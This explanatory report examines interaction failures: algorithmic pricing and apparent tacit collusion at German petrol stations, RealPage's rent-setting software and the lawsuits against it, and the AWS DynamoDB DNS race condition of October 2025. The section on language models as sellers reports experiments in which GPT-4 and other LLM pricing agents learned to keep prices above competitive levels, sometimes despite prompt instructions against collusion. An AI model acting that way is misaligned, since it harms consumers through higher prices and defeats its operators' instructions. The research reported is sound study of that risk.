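Real petrol stations respond within hours, and they usually match a cut for a while instead of giving up all profit for good. Small differences in response time can still determine whether a cut is profitable. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €24. One cuts its price by a cent and wins half of its rival's customers, so it sells 450 litres at a margin of 7 cents and earns €31.50, a gain of €7.50 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €21 an hour for three hours and then return to the old price. The station that cut first loses €9 over those three hours. Its cut is profitable overall if the rival takes 80 minutes to respond, because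 it gains €10 before then, but not if the rival takes 50 minutes, because it gains only €6.25.

Most of these numbers are invented, but researchers measured the average response times of 80 and 50 minutes at German stations before and after their pricing changed.

### Finding the stations that used the software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how pricing software affected competition in a real market. It used records from the German government's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which the working paper of the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. The data cover 16,027 stations, with prices for every minute from 2014 to 2019, although the main analysis uses 2016 to 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price. The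 margin averaged 7.9 cents a litre, on a pump price of about €1.34.

One product on sale was PriceCast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. It trains on past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather, then sets prices and learns from the sales that follow. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study and summarised it for competition lawyers, report that software companies say most customers let such programs run without human intervention.

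The records don't show which stations used this software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they looked for a structural break, meaning a lasting shift in its pricing, by comparing the periods before and after each week and keeping the week with the strongest statistical difference. In the working paper, they looked for breaks in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Stations with a break went from five price changes a day to nine on average, and the typical change shrank from 4.1 cents to 3.4.

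About 92% of the stations tested had a significant break in the number of price changes, so a single break is weak evidence that a station adopted the software. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures showed breaks within eight weeks of each other, which gave 4,441 adopters. Most of their breaks fell in mid-2017, when the trade press reported that the software was coming onto the market. This timing supports the method, but anything else that changed pricing across the industry that summer would have produced the same pattern.

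### What happened to margins

Even before they adopted the software, adopters tended to be in denser areas and to face more competitors than other stations. A direct comparison that adjusted for station, month and local conditions found no effect of adoption on margins, but Assad and colleagues argue that unobserved differences, such as the quality of management, hid the effect.

To get around this problem they used an instrument, something that changes a station's chance of adopting the software but affects its margins in no other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign that headquarters supported the software. Headquarters may pay for training or equipment across hundreds of stations, but is unlikely to do so because of conditions at one of them. In the working paper, a 10-percentage-point rise in that share raised a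 station's chance of having adopted by about 6.5 points.

With this method adoption did raise margins. The researchers changed their measures between the working paper and the journal article, and the estimates grew:

| | Working paper, September 2020 | Journal article, as summarised by Clark and Ershov |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | Number of price changes, their size, response to rivals | Number of price changes, response to rivals, to oil prices and to local weather |
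| Longest time between breaks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Share of stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Rise in average margin | 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all local stations adopted | 28% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, puts the last figure at 30%. Every version reports a rise in margins, but its size is much less certain.

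If software raised a station's profit without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better, it should also help stations with no rival nearby. The journal article reports higher margins only at stations with local competitors. The working paper's evidence was weaker. Treating each postcode as a market, it estimated a rise of 0.8 cents for stations with competitors and 0.4 cents for those without, but the smaller estimate was too imprecise to rule out either zero or 0.8 cents. When only stations within a kilometre were counted as rivals, stations without one gained too, possibly because many had a competitor slightly further away.

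The instrument cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of any change a headquarters made to its general pricing policy at the same time. The difference between stations with and without rivals also helps with this weakness, because a policy of charging more everywhere should have raised margins at isolated stations as well.

The most direct evidence comes from postcodes with exactly two stations. When one station adopted pricing software, average margins did not change. When both adopted it, margins rose by 2.2 cents a litre in the working paper, or about €1.30 on a 50-litre tank including sales tax. This is close to the replacement test for an interaction failure, because the harm disappears when a person sets prices at one of the two stations. In the journal article, too, margins in markets with two or three stations rose only where every station had adopted the software.

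However, fewer than 200 of the two-station postcodes had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-cent rise is about 0.4 to 4 cents. The researchers also tried local broadband quality as the instrument and again found that adoption raised margins, but by about five times as much. They could not apply this check to pairs of stations because both stations in a postcode have the same broadband quality.

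### The first year after adoption

The working paper also tracked margins month by month after both stations in a postcode had adopted. Margins did not clearly change for roughly the first year. They then rose, peaking 20 to 22 months after adoption at around 3 cents a litre above the starting level. Estimates for later months vary widely because they rest on few observations.

Because of the delay, Assad and colleagues favour the explanation that the programs had to learn to avoid price wars, which would have taken time. If the programs had simply been bad at competing, margins should have been high from the start. The researchers note that human cartels have also been slow to raise prices, with vitamin producers in the 1990s taking several years.

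The delay is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis ends in December 2018, so it could follow a market for 20 months only if both stations had adopted the software by spring 2017, before it was widely on sale. Some early breaks in pricing behaviour may reflect Shell's 2015 price-matching scheme rather than adoption. The researchers repeated the main station-level analysis without the postcodes where Shell operated and still found a 6% rise, but that analysis does not show when the increase happened. Owners may also have taken a year to trust the programs with full control, in which case people did some of the learning.

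The journal article adds evidence that where all local stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This kind of response makes undercutting unprofitable. However, stations competing fiercely would also match cuts quickly, so the pattern suggests collusion only when combined with the higher margins.

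### Other explanations for the higher margins

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Brown and MacKay, offers an explanation without collusion. In its model, simple programs that react to rivals can raise prices even though each firm is competing as hard as it can, because a firm has less reason to cut its price if it knows its rival will match the cut at once. The model also predicts that when only one firm adopts faster software, the slower firm should have higher margins than its rival. The German researchers found no increase in margins at stations whose only competitor had adopted the software. That counts against this version of the theory, but faster reactions could still raise prices in some other way that doesn't involve learned punishment.

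The method might also misidentify adopters. A station where a person sets prices might change them more often because its rival had started to, and the method would then count both stations as adopters when only one was. This cannot have happened everywhere, since about 450 of the two-station postcodes only ever had one adopter. But nobody has checked the list of inferred adopters against the software companies' customer records, and mistakes in it could make the estimates too high or too low.

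The price data also cannot show what anyone intended. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand, and they can't tell whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If one supplier's program collected data from two neighbouring stations and recommended prices to both, that supplier would be coordinating them. The case would then be closer to the American disputes over software shared by competing landlords than to two independent programs learning not to undercut each other.

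*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of research, rated the working paper "weak positive" evidence. That rating seems fair for the claim that programs learned to collude. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that margins rose where competing stations all adopted pricing software.

### Learning algorithms in simulated markets

Laboratory work can show the mechanism because the experimenter can see everything the programs do. In the best-known study, published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the latest prices in the market. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table after seeing the result. The programs exchange no messages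 and have no instruction to cooperate.

The sellers still learned to keep prices high and to punish a price cut with temporary cuts of their own. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) replicated the main result using a version of the original program rewritten in another language. It found profit gains of 70–90%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

Under the settings that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists for this simulated market, each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92. A gain of 80% therefore puts each seller's profits about 41% above the competitive level.

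Critics doubt that real sellers could learn this way, because Q-learning is very slow. Assad and colleagues point out that margins in the original simulations barely moved for more than 500,000 periods. That is almost five years if a period lasts five minutes, or about 150 years if the seller learns only when it changes its price, nine times a day. Companies can shorten this by training programs in simulation before selling them, but the researchers suggest behaviour could still take up to a year to settle. That is close to the delay in the German data, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody outside the companies knows exactly how their programs learn.

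Another objection is that the result may be fragile. Different learning methods, or different combinations of programs, can make a market more competitive. The result also depends on whether firms choose to use such programs. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, people could set prices themselves or let a program do it, one trained similarly to those of Calvano and his co-authors. Between 45% and 86% used the program, depending on the treatment and the stage of the experiment, but there was "only limited evidence" that the programs made collusion more likely.

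### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning is much weaker for language models, which are already trained before they start setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, into the simulated market from Calvano et al. They first checked that the model could find a profitable price when it had no competitor. Then they ran pairs of agents for 300 periods, telling each agent to maximise long-run profit and giving it a record of recent prices and results. At nine price changes a day, 300 periods would take about a month.

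The pairs settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on harmless-looking wording in their instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes two versions. The first stressed avoiding actions that would undermine profitability. The second mentioned exploring risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that charging less than a competitor can increase sales. The first produced higher prices, although neither mentioned collusion. A later study that reused the prompts, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), labels the first "Collusive" and the second "Competitive".

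*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports collusion among agents using a model with only 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The experimenters first led the agents to expect roughly competitive prices, to see whether prices would stay there or drift upwards over 300 periods. Random noise in the market did not break up the collusion and, if anything, seemed to make it worse.

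Researchers disagree about how easily differences between sellers would prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two matched agents that both put weight on future profits keep prices high, and that differences between them weaken this effect. The same held for GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. But a difference in model size alone did little to weaken collusion and could even support it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

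The evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works is also mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, such an instruction affected the agents' prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism did. So a company can't assume that its pricing agent will compete fairly just because it was told to.

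These experiments are much simpler than a real market. Most have two sellers, stable demand and no new competitors. The experimenters also choose how much weight the agents give to future profits, which matters a great deal in the theory. The experiments show that language models can quickly learn to avoid price wars, but not how often companies will set them up in ways that allow it.

### The five measures for petrol prices

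If the working paper's timing is right, the harm began about a year after deployment. The software became widely available in mid-2017, and margins began to rise roughly 12 months after both stations in a market had adopted it. The gap could be longer if counted from the first use of such software anywhere, since a2i Systems had offered its product in Denmark since 2011. The harm also developed slowly, with margins taking another eight to ten months to peak.

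The rise in margins was hard to detect. In a market where both stations adopted the software in mid-2017, margins would have begun to rise about two years before the researchers circulated their results in 2020. The journal published the results in 2024. Drivers had little chance of noticing the increase, estimated at about 2.6 cents at the pump including tax when both stations adopted, because a station with the new pricing pattern changed its price about nine times a day, typically by 3.4 cents.

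The researchers' task was harder because the dates when stations adopted pricing software were hidden. DICE, a German research institute, could report that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre soon after a later German fuel-price rule took effect, because the date of the rule was public. Germany also has unusually good, open price data, which lets pricing programs track rivals closely and so may help sellers collude as well as help researchers detect collusion.

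Even in 2020, the researchers had no power to act on their findings. In 2018 Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government on competition, had called for further monitoring before any decision on whether to change the law. On the working paper's timing, margins in some German markets were already rising by then. A British expert panel took a similar position to the Commission's in 2019. This meant deferring action until a first failure, and it shows how long the delay d in the condition F + d + L ≤ H can be.

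The response delay has no clear starting point, because even if the authorities had recognised the problem, they would have had no obvious way to stop it. Under competition law, authorities mostly look for communication between firms. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not break the law in most countries. A circuit breaker would not help either, because margins that rise gradually by two or three cents would never cross any sensible limit.

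Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities start with a census of the software in use, which would need little new research and would supply the missing adoption dates. They also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. It is harder to judge how long reliable tests would take to develop. If a few words in a prompt can change how a language model sets prices, a program that passes a test with one prompt could still collude when given another.

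## Rent-setting software in the United States

Many competing American landlords gave private data to one software company, RealPage of Texas, whose programs then recommended rents to all of them. This gave landlords a more direct way to raise prices than at German petrol stations, where separate programs may have learned from experience that cutting prices does not increase profits. Most of the resulting lawsuits over RealPage have ended in settlements, and no court has decided whether the company broke the law.

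### How the programs worked

RealPage sold three products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from its main competitor in 2017. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), YieldStar and AIRM drew on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage took this data from the software that landlords already used to collect rent and keep accounts. The programs then estimated supply and demand at each building and recommended rents. A landlord could not look up a particular rival's figures, but the rents recommended to it depended on those figures.

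LRO relied on information that landlords typed in themselves. Its main developer told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that he had used public market data to avoid concerns about collusion. According to the Justice Department, however, users entered some private data.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. The government alleged that RealPage pushed customers to accept recommendations automatically and made rejecting them tedious. It also objected to the programs' price limits, which came from competitors' data and allowed recommendations to go above the ceiling but not below the floor.

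### A borderline interaction failure

Whether this counts as an interaction failure depends on how the programs chose rents, which outsiders do not know. If RealPage wrote them to maximise its customers' combined profit, the fault lay in the design of a single system. But rents could also have ended up too high even if the programs sought the best price for each building separately, which would be an interaction failure.

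Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, list several ways this could happen. One is that buildings change their prices at the same time. Suppose two neighbouring buildings use the same program and both raise rents by 5%. Tenants gain little by moving across the road, so few leave. If the program uses only each building's own records, it will estimate that price has little effect on whether tenants stay and recommend another rise.

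The mistake could be large. They estimate that a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but only about 1.3% if all the buildings in their data do the same. In this version, neither building's software would have caused the harm alone, so the case fits the definition even though one company supplied both copies. If RealPage programmed the copies to coordinate, the case doesn't fit.

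### Measuring the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted the software and when. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used pricing software.

Such software can raise rents without any coordination between landlords, by responding sooner when demand grows. Faster responses and coordination should have different effects in a recession. Software that responds faster to demand should cut rents and fill more flats, while coordinating landlords should keep rents high and accept vacancies. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings using the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings nearby. In the recovery they had higher rents and lower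 occupancy, which is consistent with both explanations.

A comparison between neighbourhoods gave some evidence of coordination. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the program had only helped them respond faster to demand, rents and occupancy would have risen or fallen together. But differences in costs could produce the same pattern, so the researchers ran a more formal test.

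They estimated how readily renters in ten cities switch between buildings when rents change. They used this to calculate the markup (the gap between the rent and the cost of supplying one more flat) under two theories. In the first, each landlord maximises its own profit, and in the second, all users of a program maximise their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the cost implied by that theory. If the theory is right, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to how much competition a building faces, because a nearby rival doesn't make a building more expensive to run.

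For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better both among users of RealPage's own software (test statistic 2.93) and among users of LRO (2.67), against a usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs, and the result for the merged company in 2018 and 2019 was inconclusive.

The difference between the two markups averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. The difference would have been $53 if the merged company had fully coordinated all its customers.

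*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, estimates a larger cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, in buildings that used RealPage's software.

| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2023 |
| Extra rent per apartment | $25 a month | $70 a month |
| National total | About $1.25 billion a year | $3.8 billion a year |
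| Coordination | Tested | Assumed |

The first total is $25 multiplied by the 4.2 million apartments that used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion, which is more than their figures imply.

The Council's method, set out in its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), uses a standard formula for a seller that maximises profit:

(rent − cost) / rent = 1/ε,

where ε is the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. The Council took ε to be 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for the whole market, from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. For the users of one program, it drew a straight line between the two according to their share of the market.

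Suppose a program covers 22% of apartments and the rent is $1,750, figures chosen here to match the national average. Then ε is about 4.16, and the formula gives a cost of $1,329. A landlord with that cost who set rents independently would use an ε of 4.79 and charge $1,680, which is $70 less.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two values of ε to 3.26 and 1.30. In this example, these would raise the $70 to about $118, so they don't explain why the Council's estimate is so much higher. The straight line may be part of the reason. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, about four in five households that leave a building move somewhere outside their data, so coordinating landlords would win back few of each other's tenants. Rents and software use had also changed by 2023. PYMNTS reports another possible reason for the low estimate from Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, which is that nearly full buildings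 have little room for a rival's tenants, so they already compete less and coordination raises rents less.

Both studies call their totals lower bounds, because other landlords probably raised their rents too. That holds only if the software's users were coordinating, which the Council assumed. Calder-Wang and Kim have better grounds for thinking so, but they never saw the algorithm and say their results cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, an early draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that sharing information can change prices even when nobody colludes. For now, $25 is the better estimate, though it is far from certain.

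### RealPage's defence

RealPage told ProPublica that it used aggregated data legally and that its programs gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It added that landlords who set rents by hand usually phone competitors to ask what they charge, and that this could itself lead to collusion. The company's lawyer later said its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects", ProPublica reported.

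The recession results support part of this. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2009 to 2011, landlords without the software set markups at about one and a half times the most profitable level. Faster price cuts helped both landlords and tenants. From 2012 onwards, the same landlords set markups below that level, so more profitable pricing meant higher rents.

The claim about vacancies is harder to accept for the years after the recession. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive said that a large customer had lowered its occupancy target from 97% or 98% to 95% with YieldStar, and that its revenue had risen by 3% to 4%. A landlord acting alone can also profit from leaving some flats empty, so this doesn't prove coordination.

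### The legal response

The law already covered part of the practice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American airlines used shared software to show each other planned fares before the public saw them. The Justice Department estimated the cost to travellers at more than a billion dollars, and eight airlines settled. Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main architects, had run revenue management at one of them, Alaska Airlines.

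ProPublica published its investigation of RealPage in October 2022, and renters soon filed dozens of lawsuits. A central issue was how much the renters had to prove. American courts treat straightforward price fixing between competitors as illegal in itself. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition and the court to weigh any benefits.

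The federal court in Tennessee that heard the renters' cases applied the rule of reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court noted that landlords had joined the program at different times, had not communicated directly with each other and did not always follow its recommendations. In a similar case against Yardi, a smaller supplier, a federal court in Washington state applied a stricter standard. McQuade (2025) argues that current law doesn't deal adequately with RealPage's scheme and that new legislation is needed.

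The Justice Department sued in August 2024. It didn't have to show that landlords had agreed on a price, because it alleged that they had agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. It added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025 and proposed a settlement with RealPage that November. The main terms were:

- When recommending a rent, the software generally may not use competitors' private data.
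- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones trained on private data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- If a landlord lets prices go above the ceiling, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage.
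- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the settlement lasts seven years, or four if the government ends it early.

Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage pays no penalty and admits no wrongdoing. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the department to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules.

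LRO relied much less on competitors' private data than YieldStar did, yet Calder-Wang and Kim's test also favoured the hypothesis that LRO's users maximised joint profits. If that finding is right, removing private data may not be enough to prevent this.

New York and California passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data, even if the data are public. RealPage challenged it in court the next month on free-speech grounds. California's law applies to every industry and forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits over such conduct harder to dismiss early.

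A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case continued (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). In October 2026, the Tennessee court approved nearly $360 million in settlements with renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

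Those settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and renters can claim until 29 January 2027, according to the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The money comes to about $1 per apartment per month, before legal fees, when spread over 4.2 million apartments for those seven years. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the sum reflects what the parties would accept, so it is a poor measure of the harm.

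### What took the time

| Step | Date | Years since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords start using the software | About 2005 | 0 |
| Justice Department reviews the LRO purchase | 2017 | 12 |
| ProPublica's investigation | October 2022 | 17 |
| First draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study | March 2023 | 18 |
| Justice Department sues | August 2024 | 19 |
| Proposed settlement | November 2025 | 20 |

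Most of the delay came before anyone with the power to act treated the practice as a problem, although RealPage had not hidden it. The company advertised that YieldStar could help landlords beat the market by 3% to 7%, and in 2007 a property executive told a trade publication that "a rising tide lifts all boats". The Justice Department examined the company for months in 2017 before letting it buy LRO.

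A general warning did not help much either. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect competitors' confidential plans and tell them all what to charge, she argued, an algorithm probably isn't either. Journalists did not connect that idea to the rental market until five years later, and their reporting led to lawsuits.

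Proving harm took less time once people were looking. Calder-Wang and Kim circulated a preliminary draft of *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023) five months after ProPublica's article. Much of their evidence was years old, so someone could have started sooner. But a study finished in 2010 might well have found no harm, because the software's users were then charging less than their competitors. The paper's formal test also relies on a method that economists published in 2021. Research in the mid-2010s would have had a better chance of finding the problem, because rents at buildings using the software were by then higher than at similar buildings.

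Applying existing law to rent-setting software took about three years, from the first lawsuits to the proposed settlement. Earlier legal research might have shortened that somewhat, and a study of the market before 2017 would have given the merger reviewers something specific to test. But Calder-Wang and Kim found that the merger itself had no significant effect on rents by 2019, so blocking it might have made little difference by then.

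### The five measures for rents

If the markup estimates are right, the software was causing harm within about four years of its deployment. By those estimates, coordination added about $14 a month per apartment in 2009, the first year they cover. But users of the software were charging less than similar buildings at the time. They did not clearly charge more until around 2013 or 2014, eight or nine years after deployment.

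The estimated markup grew slowly across the market, from $14 to $25 over ten years. Rents at individual buildings could rise much faster. Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months.

If ProPublica's article marks the moment of recognition, the detection delay was at least 13 years counting from 2009, or about nine counting from 2013. The first firm evidence that someone able to act had recognised the harm was the Justice Department's lawsuit, which came almost two years after the article.

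RealPage had to follow the settlement's terms from November 2025, before the judge approved them. The response delay was therefore 15 months from that lawsuit, or 37 months from the article.

The lead time is uncertain because it isn't clear that the remedy works. Restricting the data needed little new research, and San Francisco banned this kind of rent-setting software in 2024, two years after the article. Finding out whether rents have become more competitive will take longer, because researchers need data from after the change and have to separate its effect from everything else that affects rents.

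## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, cut off one of the company's main databases. The failure was immediate, whereas landlords had used rent-setting software for about 17 years before journalists questioned it. The AWS processes involved no AI or learning. The fault was a race condition, a term engineers were already using in the 1950s, which means that the result depended on which of several processes happened to act first.

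### How a database lost its address

Programs connect over the internet using numerical addresses, which they look up by name in the Domain Name System (DNS). A DNS record lists the addresses for a name. A program that needs DynamoDB, the AWS database service, looks up DynamoDB's name to get an address. If the record is empty, the program can't connect, even if the database is running normally.

The addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines or removes faulty ones, so software keeps the records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each put the latest plan into DNS. They run in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

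Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and if the lock is taken, an Enactor waits and tries again. Normally they all fail to get the lock about equally often. That night one Enactor failed several times in a row and fell far behind.

It had checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in use. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

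| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | | Starts clearing out plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | | 110 |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

Each process followed a sensible rule. Plan 110 was the newest when the delayed Enactor checked it, and AWS has to delete old plans or it could run out of DNS records. If either Enactor had finished before the other started, the record would have ended on plan 145. If the delayed one had gone first, 145 would have replaced 110, and if the fast one had gone first, the check would have rejected 110. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, calls the failure a classic flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on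 it later, when it may no longer be true.

The next plan should have refilled the record almost at once, but a safety feature prevented this. With every update, the Enactors also save a pointer to the previous plan so that staff can go back to it. The update and the saved pointer must succeed or fail together. Because the plan in use no longer existed, there was nothing to point to, and every later update failed. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

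The outage counts as an interaction failure because a single Enactor, working through the plans in order, would not have restored plan 110 after plan 145. It is a less clear case than the 2010 crash, since one company owned all the processes and the inability to handle a missing plan was an ordinary bug. Howard said that without that bug, the outage would still have been very large, but AWS would have recovered quickly.

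### The spread to other services

Many of AWS's own services store their data in DynamoDB. The times below are Pacific, as in AWS's account. The machines are in Virginia, which is three hours ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The DNS record loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record |
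| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start some new virtual servers again |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off a safeguard that is removing working equipment |
| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual-server service recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends, by AWS's reckoning |

The disruption to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, lasted about 14 hours. Virtual servers already running were unaffected. EC2's management software has to renew what AWS calls a lease with each physical machine every few minutes, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. As the leases ran out, EC2 could no longer start new virtual servers on those machines.

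Restoring DynamoDB then set off a second failure. The management software tried to renew all the expired leases at once, and the requests timed out before it could complete them. Suppose the software handles 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and the software detects the expiry only after processing the request. It can clear a queue of 4,000, but in a queue of 20,000 only the first 5,000 succeed. The other 15,000 expire, go to the back, wait another 15 minutes and expire again, so the software keeps working but renews no more leases. AWS had no set procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues.

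The delay had also left a backlog of network settings, so new servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested these servers before their connections worked, took them out of service, and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system and triggered a safeguard that took healthy equipment out of use. Like the trading halts of August 2015, the safeguard removed something that other parts of the system needed.

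Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, interviewed Aleksey Charapko, a computer scientist who studies metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the original cause is gone. He compares them to a cereal box that takes a small jolt to knock over and more effort to stand back up. He suspected that a metastable failure had contributed to this outage, and AWS's account of the lease queue fits his description well.

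Some effects outlasted the official end. Part of AWS's data-analysis service was unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours later.

### The cost

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Insurers probably paid for only a small part of this. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts the likely figure at about $40 million. Waiting periods may be one reason, since Parametrix's own policies for the affected region usually pay only after three hours or more, and the worst phase lasted 2 hours 36 minutes.

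The outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). The Salina Post (2025) wrote that the outage-tracking website Downdetector received more than 11 million reports of problems.

All the loss estimates are early ones from companies with a business interest in cyber insurance, but they allow a rough comparison with the failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that Parametrix put American losses from that failure at over $5 billion, at least about eight times the estimates for the Amazon outage. The CrowdStrike failure was a fault in a single system, so interaction failures are not always more expensive.

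### Why a familiar fault got through

One could conclude from the outage that knowing about a type of interaction failure for decades does not prevent it. Race conditions contributed to deaths in the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. AWS also had expertise in formal modelling, in which a computer checks a mathematical description of a system for any sequence of steps that breaks a rule. A 2022 Amazon paper that Markus quotes in an online discussion describes such a model for the part of DynamoDB that copies data between machines.

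Nobody at AWS had modelled the DNS software before the outage. When engineers modelled it afterwards, they found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, points out that a model made at the design stage would therefore not have caught it. Ordinary testing could easily miss the race too. Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers it.

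Outsiders reproduced the race within weeks. Younas (2025) set out to reproduce it with a standard checking tool, though he acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Demirbas had ChatGPT translate Younas's model into another modelling language. The translation at first showed no race because it treated all of an Enactor's work as one indivisible step. The race appeared once he split that step into three. A checking tool therefore finds a race only if the person using it allows for interruptions in the right places.

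Other AWS services' dependence on DynamoDB was an old weakness too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that also spread from DynamoDB to other services in the same region.

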